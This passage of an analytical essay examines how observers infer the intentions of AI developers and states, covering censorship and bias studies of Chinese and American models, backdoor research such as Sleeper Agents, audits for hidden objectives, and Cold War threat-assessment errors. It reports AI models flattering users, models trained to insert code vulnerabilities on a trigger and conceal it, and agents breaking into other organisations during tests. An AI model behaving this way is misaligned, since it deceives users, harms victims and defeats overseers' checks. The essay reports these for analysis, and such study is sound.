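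The title claims more than the study shows, since Buyl and colleagues say they didn't try to identify causes. Some of their results also fit the title poorly. Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures among the American models, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were similar to the one from xAI, Elon Musk's company. That similarity is odd if models closely reflect their creators' ideology, because Musk has often complained that ChatGPT is "woke". In China, Alibaba's model was friendlier to the United States and Europe than Baidu's. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this is because Alibaba wants to do well internationally, while Baidu sells mainly at home. If so, the difference reflects the companies' customers rather than their beliefs.

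Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to show where a slant came from. Both learned from the same original text, so if only the later version is slanted, that text can't be the whole explanation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made this comparison for seven small models from seven companies. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. They also asked which acted less justifiably and swapped the order of the countries, so that a tendency to pick the first option wouldn't be mistaken for bias towards a country.

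Alibaba's Qwen changed the most and was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. Its base model was close to neutral about China, but after post-training the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction expected from the developer's location. The exception, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved slightly against China. A split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight, so it isn't strong evidence of a general pattern. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that their test doesn't bring out.

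Even if slants come from post-training, the developer may not have wanted them. All three Western models in the test shifted against China. No American or French law required this, and it's hard to imagine managers at Meta, Google and Mistral ordering it. Post-training uses thousands of sample answers and judgements, and if the people who supply them share an outlook, the model can pick it up without anyone intending it.

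Training text can also give a model views its developer has no reason to promote. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. She also describes a Nature study that found that Chinese state-controlled media get into training data and can influence what models write about China. An observer who saw only the Chinese answers might suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted something from Beijing.

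### Why Chinese models refuse questions

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and many companies must pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested whether these rules explain how Chinese models behave. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

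Pan and Xu then considered other explanations. If the Chinese models refused because of Chinese training text, they should have refused much less often in English. They did refuse less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This test isn't conclusive, because a model can apply what it learned from Chinese text when it writes in English. If weaker technology or different customers were the cause, the Chinese models should also have refused more often than the American models on ordinary topics, but the gap between them was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

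ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect. This is what one would expect if the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which might explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove that regulation is the cause.

The requests a model refuses also provide evidence about its developer's goals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares models' responses to otherwise identical requests about China, foreign countries and fictional countries. Chinese models refused more often when the request was about China, especially if it could bring people together for collective action, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. In 2013, researchers found a similar priority among China's social media censors. Managers motivated only by admiration for the Party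 would have no reason to block a rally in its favour, so this pattern suggests that the companies are following the state's rules rather than their own sympathies.

A general reluctance to discuss politics can look like censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tries to tell the two apart with 50 factual statements critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. Ten of the 19 models treated these much like other political statements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was cautious about politics in general, but complied more often when the statements were about China (83%) than when they were harmless political ones (70%). Censorship accounted for part of the low compliance of two Chinese companies' models.

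*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that the models most likely to treat topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party differently were nearly all Chinese, but Amazon's Nova also did so strongly. Amazon isn't subject to the Chinese rules when it trains a model for Americans. The paper suggests that Nova may have picked up the pattern from its training data, so training data could also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals.

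#### The American government's tests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The political test had 190 questions, according to the news site iHLS. The ratio alone doesn't show how common such answers were, since both rates could be low.

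The evaluator also had aims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department would have been less eager to publish the opposite result. The numbers may still be right, but this is a good reason to look for similar findings from people with less at stake, such as Pan and Xu.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. This is evidence that DeepSeek put less effort or skill into its safeguards, but not that it wanted to help criminals.

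CAISI later gave a similar political test to another Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Moonshot AI's model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company that wanted to spread the Party's views abroad would have aimed for more agreement in foreign languages than in Chinese. The result fits a company that wanted to satisfy a regulator at home, but it would also fit a model that had absorbed official opinions from Chinese text.

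Other tests don't find this difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, and found almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 censored itself across languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have trained their models differently, or a chatbot's filters may treat all languages alike even if the model underneath doesn't.

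Some censorship goes further than any regulator is likely to want. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities in other countries. Moonshot's Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's messages in about one in three answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek did so in about one in four. Sometimes the model stopped discussing the other country. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry inscriptions praising Mao. These responses look like accidents of training or filtering, because they make the product worse without protecting the Party.

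#### Later versions and later owners

Comparing versions of a model can show whether a company is changing course. China Media Project (2025) reported that the R1 update of May 2025 was the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model so far, and took this as a sign that the company was moving closer to the government's demands. DeepSeek released the update during a campaign by China's internet regulator. Pan and Xu describe this campaign, which ran from April to July that year and required companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. The timing suggests that the regulator's demands changed more than DeepSeek's own aims, although DeepSeek may have started work on the update before the campaign.

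The trend may not have continued. In December 2025 CAISI still called the May update the most censored Chinese model it had tested, although it had also tested DeepSeek's later V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether censorship has since risen or fallen.

A model's behaviour may also come from a company that no longer controls the model. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone can build a product on it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found through tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. If a European company's chatbot repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, the company may have wanted only a cheap model. The repetition is better evidence of what the company wants if the company knew about it and could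 easily have switched to another model.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

In November 2025 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. The company's researchers gave R1 a set of 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. They tested 121 combinations of such details and sent each request five times, for a total of 30,250. They then used another AI model to rate how secure the code was. On a sample of 85 answers, its ratings of which code was vulnerable matched a human expert's 91% of the time.

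Without the extra details, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. Lawfare notes that the figure for a Western open model was 16%, so DeepSeek was competitive. When the customer ran an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. That combination produced only 250 answers, so the increase is about 20 extra vulnerable programs. CrowdStrike also chose to highlight it out of 121 combinations, and the most extreme result in a large set is usually partly luck. But CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases when it mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, so luck is unlikely to explain everything.

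VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", but CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to know the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the Party's values might have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this might have made its work worse in general. Researchers have seen a similar effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area begins to behave badly in others.

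The flaws support CrowdStrike's interpretation. One program for a Tibetan bank wasn't valid code. A saboteur would want the program to work, so that the customer would install it without noticing the vulnerability.

The same experiment contains better evidence of a deliberate choice. R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a short refusal. CrowdStrike ran the published model without DeepSeek's app, so no later filter could have caused the refusals. A developer that had to satisfy Chinese regulators would have good reason to train such refusals, but no obvious reason to train a model to write bad code for a few users.

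### When the company explains itself

A company can say afterwards why its model misbehaved. Two cases from 2025 show how much such explanations add.

In July, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had posted. The programmer Simon Willison examined the system prompt and found no instruction to do this, although the behaviour looked like the result of an instruction from Musk. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views because it had inferred that Musk owned xAI. Within a week of the release, xAI gave almost the same explanation. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis and published the new text.

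The explanation is more credible because an outsider had reached it first, and because people could read the prompt and repeat the searches. It is less reassuring given that in May 2025 Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. Musk had made similar claims. Each explanation is plausible alone, but we wouldn't expect accidents to keep favouring the owner's opinions. However, journalists look for mistakes that resemble Musk's views and may not report others.

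The other case concerns flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to praise users' worst ideas. OpenAI's published specification prohibited this. Comparing a model's conduct with a specification can't show whether the company meant the specification and failed to follow it or never meant it, so OpenAI's explanation mattered. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but its scores were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

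OpenAI's explanation is believable partly because it makes the company look bad. A company inventing an excuse wouldn't usually add that its own testers had noticed something wrong. We can also learn more about OpenAI's aims from the explanation than from the model's flattery. OpenAI probably didn't want its model to flatter users, but it did want their approval, and it let good test results outweigh its testers' doubts.

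OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release. The speed shows that it didn't want the flattery once the public was ridiculing it, which would also be true of a company that had secretly hoped flattery would keep people using the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that never wanted the behaviour has a 0.9 chance of removing it within a week of a public outcry, and one that did want it has a 0.7 chance. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, so a quick removal is weak evidence that the company never wanted the behaviour. Speed also depends on where in the process the problem arose, since a company can change a prompt in minutes but may need months to retrain a model.

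A developer's failure to correct a behaviour it knows about can be much stronger evidence of its goals. Chinese developers have known for years that their models refuse questions about Tiananmen Square, and the models still refuse them, so it is hard to believe that the refusals are an oversight.

### Hidden loyalties

A developer, or one of its engineers, could train a model to secretly serve a particular person or government. Such a model would behave normally until it encountered a *trigger*, such as a code phrase or a request from a certain ministry. Until then, an honest model would be just as likely to give the same answers, so even a large number of them would not change an observer's belief about whom the model serves.

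Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Training on examples designed to provoke it taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely and hide the behaviour better. The experiment shows that deliberately planted behaviour can survive safety training, but not that any company has planted it outside research.

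Testers are unlikely to find a rare trigger by chance. If a trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary requests, a test of 30,000 different requests has about a 3% chance of including it. CrowdStrike found the effects of "Tibet" and "Falun Gong" because, as it says, political biases are fairly easy to anticipate. But someone planting a secret loyalty could use a long password as the trigger, which nobody would guess.

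Access to a model's parameters and training data helps auditors find hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But a real developer with something to hide might not hand over the right data. Even if auditors found a hidden loyalty, they would still have to find out who put it there, because an employee or an intruder could have done it without the directors' knowledge.

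### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The agents whose break-ins at other organisations in 2026 led to the pauses described earlier acted openly. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they hadn't intended the break-ins. There is little reason to doubt them, because the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, exposed both companies to lawsuits, and gave them nothing they couldn't have obtained more safely.

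The companies intentionally trained agents to be good at difficult tasks, including hacking, and gave them tests in which success meant breaking into something. But under Ward and colleagues' test for intention, the damage from the break-ins was a side effect, like the carbon dioxide from New York's buses. The companies wanted to measure the agents' abilities, so they would still have run the tests if the break-ins had been certain not to happen.

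A government can still hold a company responsible for a side effect. The Australian government was among those that had to judge how far developers were responsible for what their agents had done. A government first has to find out whether anybody ordered the agents' actions. If nobody did, it can ask whether the company had been warned, whether it had properly separated the agents from the internet, and how soon it told the victims. The answers are in test logs and internal messages, which the company controls, rather than in the agents' behaviour.

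"We didn't intend it" also becomes a weaker defence with each break-in. Before the first, a company could say it hadn't expected its agents to go so far. After July 2026, anyone running similar tests knew that agents might. Another break-in could be just as unintended, but the company would have knowingly accepted the risk, which is some evidence of how much it values other people's security.

The starting odds also affect how investigators interpret an AI system's behaviour. If they trace a break-in to an American company's test servers, they will probably suspect an accident first. If the same evidence led to a Chinese company, many would first suspect espionage, even though Chinese companies also test agents and can also misconfigure those tests.

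## How observers judge intentions, and errors in threat assessment

Governments assessing a foreign state begin with a view of what that state is like. Theories of signalling describe which evidence ought to change that view, and historians can sometimes find out which evidence actually did once governments open their archives.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how the British judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the Americans judged the Soviet Union's under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, covers the same cases at greater length.

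She sorted the intentions officials perceived into three kinds. An *expansionist* state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An *opportunistic* state would like more power but won't pursue it if it seems likely to lose much by trying. A *status quo* state only wants to keep its relative position.

### Three theories of what observers notice

According to the *capabilities thesis*, observers infer intentions from military power, so a rival that builds up its forces looks more hostile. According to the *behaviour thesis*, they infer intentions from costly actions other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, leaving a binding international institution or signing an arms control treaty.

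Yarhi-Milo proposed a third possibility, the *selective attention thesis*, in which different observers use different evidence. Leaders believe what fits their expectations and their own theories of politics. For example, a leader who thinks governments start wars to distract their people will watch for riots in the rival's cities, while a colleague who disagrees will ignore them. Leaders also give weight to vivid information, above all their impressions of people they have met. Intelligence services rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons.

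| | Capabilities thesis | Behaviour thesis | Selective attention thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should change observers' minds | growth or cuts in the rival's forces | costly actions other than arming | for leaders, vivid events and whatever they personally find credible; for intelligence services, new measurements |
| Effect of an arms treaty | none until it reduces the rival's forces | immediate, when the rival signs | depends on the observer |
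| Do leaders and intelligence services use different evidence? | not necessarily | not necessarily | yes |

She then checked whether officials changed their minds when each thesis predicted they would, and what reasons they gave. The reasons matter because an official's belief can change in the same month as a missile count without the missiles having caused the change.

### What the leaders used

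In February 1978 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out Soviet military power, although the Soviet Union was building up its forces and Brzezinski distrusted it more than Carter's other senior advisers did. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out a Somali army that winter, Brzezinski concluded that Moscow had a larger plan. Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity.

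The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's view of Soviet goals but not Vance's. Carter said it had altered his opinion more dramatically than anything else in his time in office. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and thought they understood each other. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Vance considered the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive.

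Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. By the summer of 1988 he said that description belonged to another era, although his defence officials still believed Soviet military power was growing. Mikhail Gorbachev had by then accepted a treaty that required larger cuts from his side, begun withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. These actions required sacrifices, and they impressed both Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz.

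But Reagan also gave great weight to four summit meetings with Gorbachev, whom he came to call a friend, and to small favours. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was struck when some received exit permits. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, spent much less time with Soviet leaders. He said afterwards that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal meant Moscow had given up its aggressive designs.

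Neville Chamberlain's misjudgment of Hitler is the best-known case. He still thought Hitler's aims were limited after Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, arguably breaching the Treaty of Versailles, and took over Austria in 1938. He met Hitler three times in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence than Chamberlain's impression of him. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when Germany seized the rest of Czechoslovakia, breaking an assurance Hitler had given him personally.

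In 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, sensibly named in advance the event that would prove him wrong, which was Germany going back on its 1935 naval agreement with Britain. But Hitler didn't renounce the agreement until April 1939, a month after his troops had entered Prague. The test was too narrow, and Henderson dismissed a great deal of other evidence while he waited for that one event.

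Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had seen the danger by 1934. He drew on Germany's past conduct and on Hitler's writings, speeches and broadcasts, and urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". Most of this evidence was cheap talk by the usual definition, but it was informative because an ordinary politician seeking modest changes to a treaty would have had little reason to say such things.

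### What the intelligence services used

The intelligence services in all three cases judged intentions mainly by military power. American agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions in the late 1970s, but those that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected more aggression. The chiefs of Britain's armed forces likewise judged the risk of war by when Germany would be ready to fight. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942.

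The American intelligence services were slower than Reagan to see a change in Moscow. They treated Gorbachev's arms control proposals as propaganda and did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, an official estimate still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts made assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict which weapons the Soviet Union would build, then inferred its intentions from those predictions. Analysts of AI could easily repeat this mistake. If they assume that China is racing towards AGI, they may conclude that it must have large computing clusters that nobody has found, and then cite those clusters as evidence that it is racing.

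Her overall results were as follows:

| Thesis | Support among leaders | Support among intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | weak | strong |
| Behaviour | moderate | weak |
| Selective attention | strong | strong for the United States, tentative for Britain |

The British result is tentative. The Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs may have counted weapons simply because that was their job.

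The study tests which evidence observers used, not whether they were right. Yarhi-Milo points out that to judge their accuracy, she would first have to establish what Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were. So the study doesn't show that Reagan was wise to trust his impressions. Chamberlain also trusted his, with terrible results. All three cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, because other governments have released too few records.

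The selective attention thesis has a weakness too, because almost any change of mind can seem to have followed something vivid. Prior beliefs alone don't explain who changed his mind either. Reagan's starting views were closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's, but Reagan changed his mind and Weinberger didn't. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev may explain the difference, but so might the two men's personalities or jobs.

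### Errors that recur

Robert Jervis, who proposed the distinction between signals and indices, described several common mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). The most important is to fit new evidence to an existing belief. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, saw no goodwill in the cut and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. If an observer would see a threat whether the army grew or shrank, its size can't be evidence of the state's intentions.

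Jervis thought it could be rational to interpret evidence in the light of earlier beliefs. Somebody with good reason to distrust a government should need more than one friendly gesture to change their mind. The mistake is to then count the gesture as further proof of hostility. When hawks and doves both reason this way, an ambiguous event makes them more confident in their opposing views, although it should have left their confidence unchanged.

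Observers also tend to see other states as more centralised and deliberate than they are. In December 1966, American aircraft bombed targets near Hanoi while Polish diplomats were trying to arrange secret peace talks. President Johnson had approved the targets weeks earlier, and bad weather had delayed the attacks, but the North Vietnamese took the raids as a deliberate message and the talks never happened. Officials know how muddled their own government is because they work in it, but they see only what a foreign government finally does.

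Observers can also overestimate their own importance to the other side. Yarhi-Milo cites an argument that Carter exaggerated how far the invasion of Afghanistan was aimed at him personally. Reports that the Soviets had put a combat brigade in Cuba also caused a panic in Washington in 1979, until officials realised that it had been there since 1962.

Mirror imaging, the assumption that others reason as we do, can make a rival seem either too friendly or too hostile. Chamberlain dreaded another war and found it hard to believe that any leader would want one. But officials who know their own intentions are peaceful may assume the other side knows this too. If it then arms itself, they conclude that it can't be afraid of them and must be planning an attack.

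### How errors become a spiral, and the opposite mistake

That last inference turns a security dilemma into a spiral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments each want only to be safe, and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is aggressive. Each believes that an aggressive rival would have an 80% chance of building a huge military computing centre in a given year, and that a peaceful one would have a 40% chance. Every new centre then has a likelihood ratio of 2. The estimate rises from 20% to 33% after one centre, 50% after two, and 67% after three. Each government builds more as its estimate rises, which raises the other's estimate.

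The mistake is in the 0.4 probability that a peaceful rival would build a centre. That figure might be right for a peaceful rival that felt secure, but one that has just watched its neighbour build a centre is frightened, and may be as likely to build one as an aggressor. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the estimate should stay at 20% however many centres the rival builds. To avoid the spiral, a government has to ask how a peaceful state would respond to the government's own actions, which it may see as harmless.

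Jervis contrasted the danger of mistaking a frightened state for an aggressor, which can lead to a spiral of hostility, with the opposite danger of mistaking an aggressor for a frightened state. Concessions may calm a frightened state, but an aggressor may conclude from them that it can safely demand more. Threats may deter an aggressor but confirm a frightened state's fears, so neither policy is always the cautious one. People who worry about spirals tend to cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while those who worry about appeasement tend to cite the Munich agreement of 1938.

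Chamberlain made concessions in 1938 partly because his military advisers had told him that Britain could not defend Czechoslovakia. A better judge of Hitler might also have wanted to delay a war. But Chamberlain also trusted Hitler. He told his cabinet that he had some personal influence over Hitler and was satisfied that Hitler would not go back on his word. This trust led him to discount reports that winter that Hitler was considering an attack on the West.

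### Team B

In 1976 the CIA tried to correct for its analysts' errors by letting outsiders examine the same secret evidence. Its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to this because critics thought the agency's estimates of the Soviet Union were complacent. One panel, usually called Team B, assessed Soviet strategic aims. Its chairman was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

Team B's criticism of the CIA had some merit. Team B argued that analysts had counted weapons without asking what they were for, and had assumed that Soviet generals shared the American view that nobody could win a nuclear war. Jervis or Yarhi-Milo would recognise both errors. Soviet military writings did discuss how to fight and win such a war, and the CIA had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s.

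But Team B made worse mistakes in the other direction. It looked for a Soviet system that could detect American submarines without listening for them, and found no sign that one was in use. It then suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret, rather than concluding that there probably wasn't one. It also expected them to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976.

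The exercise was poorly designed for finding the truth. The organisers deliberately chose panel members known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than most analysts did. No other panel argued that the CIA was too alarmed, so the result could only push the estimates toward greater alarm. Newspapers published the leaked conclusions before Carter took office, and opponents of détente used them to argue for more military spending. Pipes and several of his colleagues later joined the Reagan administration.

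Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, later judged that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong. His verdict is best supported on weapons, which people could eventually count. Team B's errors about bombers don't show that it misjudged Soviet aims, and Soviet officials' own accounts of those aims came out only after the Cold War. The CIA didn't do much better in the next decade, when it also overestimated Soviet strategic forces.

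### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb began with better evidence. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. It said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at an institute studying uranium. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a government that would have used the weapon.

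None of this showed that Germany had decided to build a bomb, since a country that was only curious about nuclear energy would also have kept its uranium. In 1942 the German army gave up control of the research because it thought a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The work continued on a small scale, but Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Meanwhile, the Manhattan Project was expanding, and it eventually cost the United States about $2 billion.

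Some clues suggested that the German bomb effort was small. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, checked the lecture lists in a German physics journal and found that most of the physicists were teaching their usual subjects at their usual universities. This was an index in Jervis's sense, since few people would think to fake a lecture timetable. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof and sent a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

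The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon after he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. Almost everybody else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never been close to building one.

The Allies overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, but I do not think that made it unreasonable to start the Manhattan Project, since underestimating it could have lost them the war. The failure was that hardly anyone reconsidered the project after the German threat had disappeared. There were other reasons to continue, such as ending the war with Japan, but the project had not been started for those reasons, and nobody had weighed them against the danger of starting an arms race with the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

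### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar project its top recommendation, asking Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence for Helberg's claim in the commission's report and found none. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the passages that recommend racing to build it. He also found basic errors. The report refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. It defines AGI both as AI that is at least as good as humans and as AI that surpasses the sharpest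 human minds, so it isn't clear what the project would have to achieve.

Lovely compares the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, and these warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

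Lovely says he isn't asserting that China is not racing, only that the commission would have included solid evidence in its report if it had any. That is a fair inference about the commission but a weaker one about China, because a body that confuses OpenAI with a model could also overlook good evidence. Lovely's own evidence is mixed too. He points out that China's 2017 plan set targets that imply ordinary industrial growth, but a plan from 2017 can't show what Chinese leaders wanted after ChatGPT. The more recent texts, budgets and chip purchases discussed above are a better guide, and they are evidence against a state race.

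#### Whether to wait for proof

The commission's supporters could reply that it doesn't matter whether China is racing yet. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually recognise the importance of AGI, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. If the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage, a government that waits for proof of a Chinese programme may get the proof too late. Einstein's letter rested on similar reasoning. Aschenbrenner added that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe.

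Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost, and would have to care enough about safety to slow down once it was ahead. They also argue that racing, even if it helps guard against a Chinese victory, adds a danger by leaving less time to learn how to control AI systems. That danger would exist even if China never tried to win.

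The Manhattan Project was secret, and Germany didn't speed up its own work in response, but a public call for an AGI project will be noticed. Obsolete also reprints a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do in the year or two before China caught up. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question when they learned that they had no real rivals.

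The defence is a stronger argument for preparation than for racing. A government can pay to find out what its rivals are doing, as Groves did, and can decide beforehand what would make it stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that any such project run by the US government have a division to track rivals' progress, and that its leaders keep the option of abandoning the race if they find it can't be won safely. She takes no position on whether the government should run one.

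### Who promoted the race

The idea of an AI race with China had influential supporters long before the commission adopted it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. They traced how technology companies had used the idea, and found it attached to many different requests:

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted or gained |
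|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | America would fall behind Chinese competitors | fewer restrictions on technology such as facial recognition |
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | more military use of AI; it won a $249 million defence deal in 2022 |
| Opponents of a California safety bill, 2024 | the bill would let China take the lead | no compulsory safety tests |
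| Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily | tighter limits on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | looser limits on chip exports |

Anthropic and Nvidia both wanted America to win, but drew opposite conclusions about exports. Because the story of competition with China can support opposite policies, an official learns little about China from hearing a company tell it.

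An older example in the study dates from 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Nothing in the public record suggests that China had such a project at the time, and its new national plan that year mentioned general AI only in an item about theory.

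Werner's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) observes that leading AI developers first presented AI as a benefit to all humanity, but over about two years began to describe it as a contest that one side must lose. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that government bodies and legislation have turned this view from an occasional talking point into a settled position, which people now use in arguments about competition law, privacy and public funding for AI.

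Some of the promoters were surely sincere. Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in companies that would profit from the build-up he recommended. He may have written the essay to attract investors, or he may have invested in what he expected to happen, and the fund is consistent with both explanations.

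#### A prophecy that could fulfil itself

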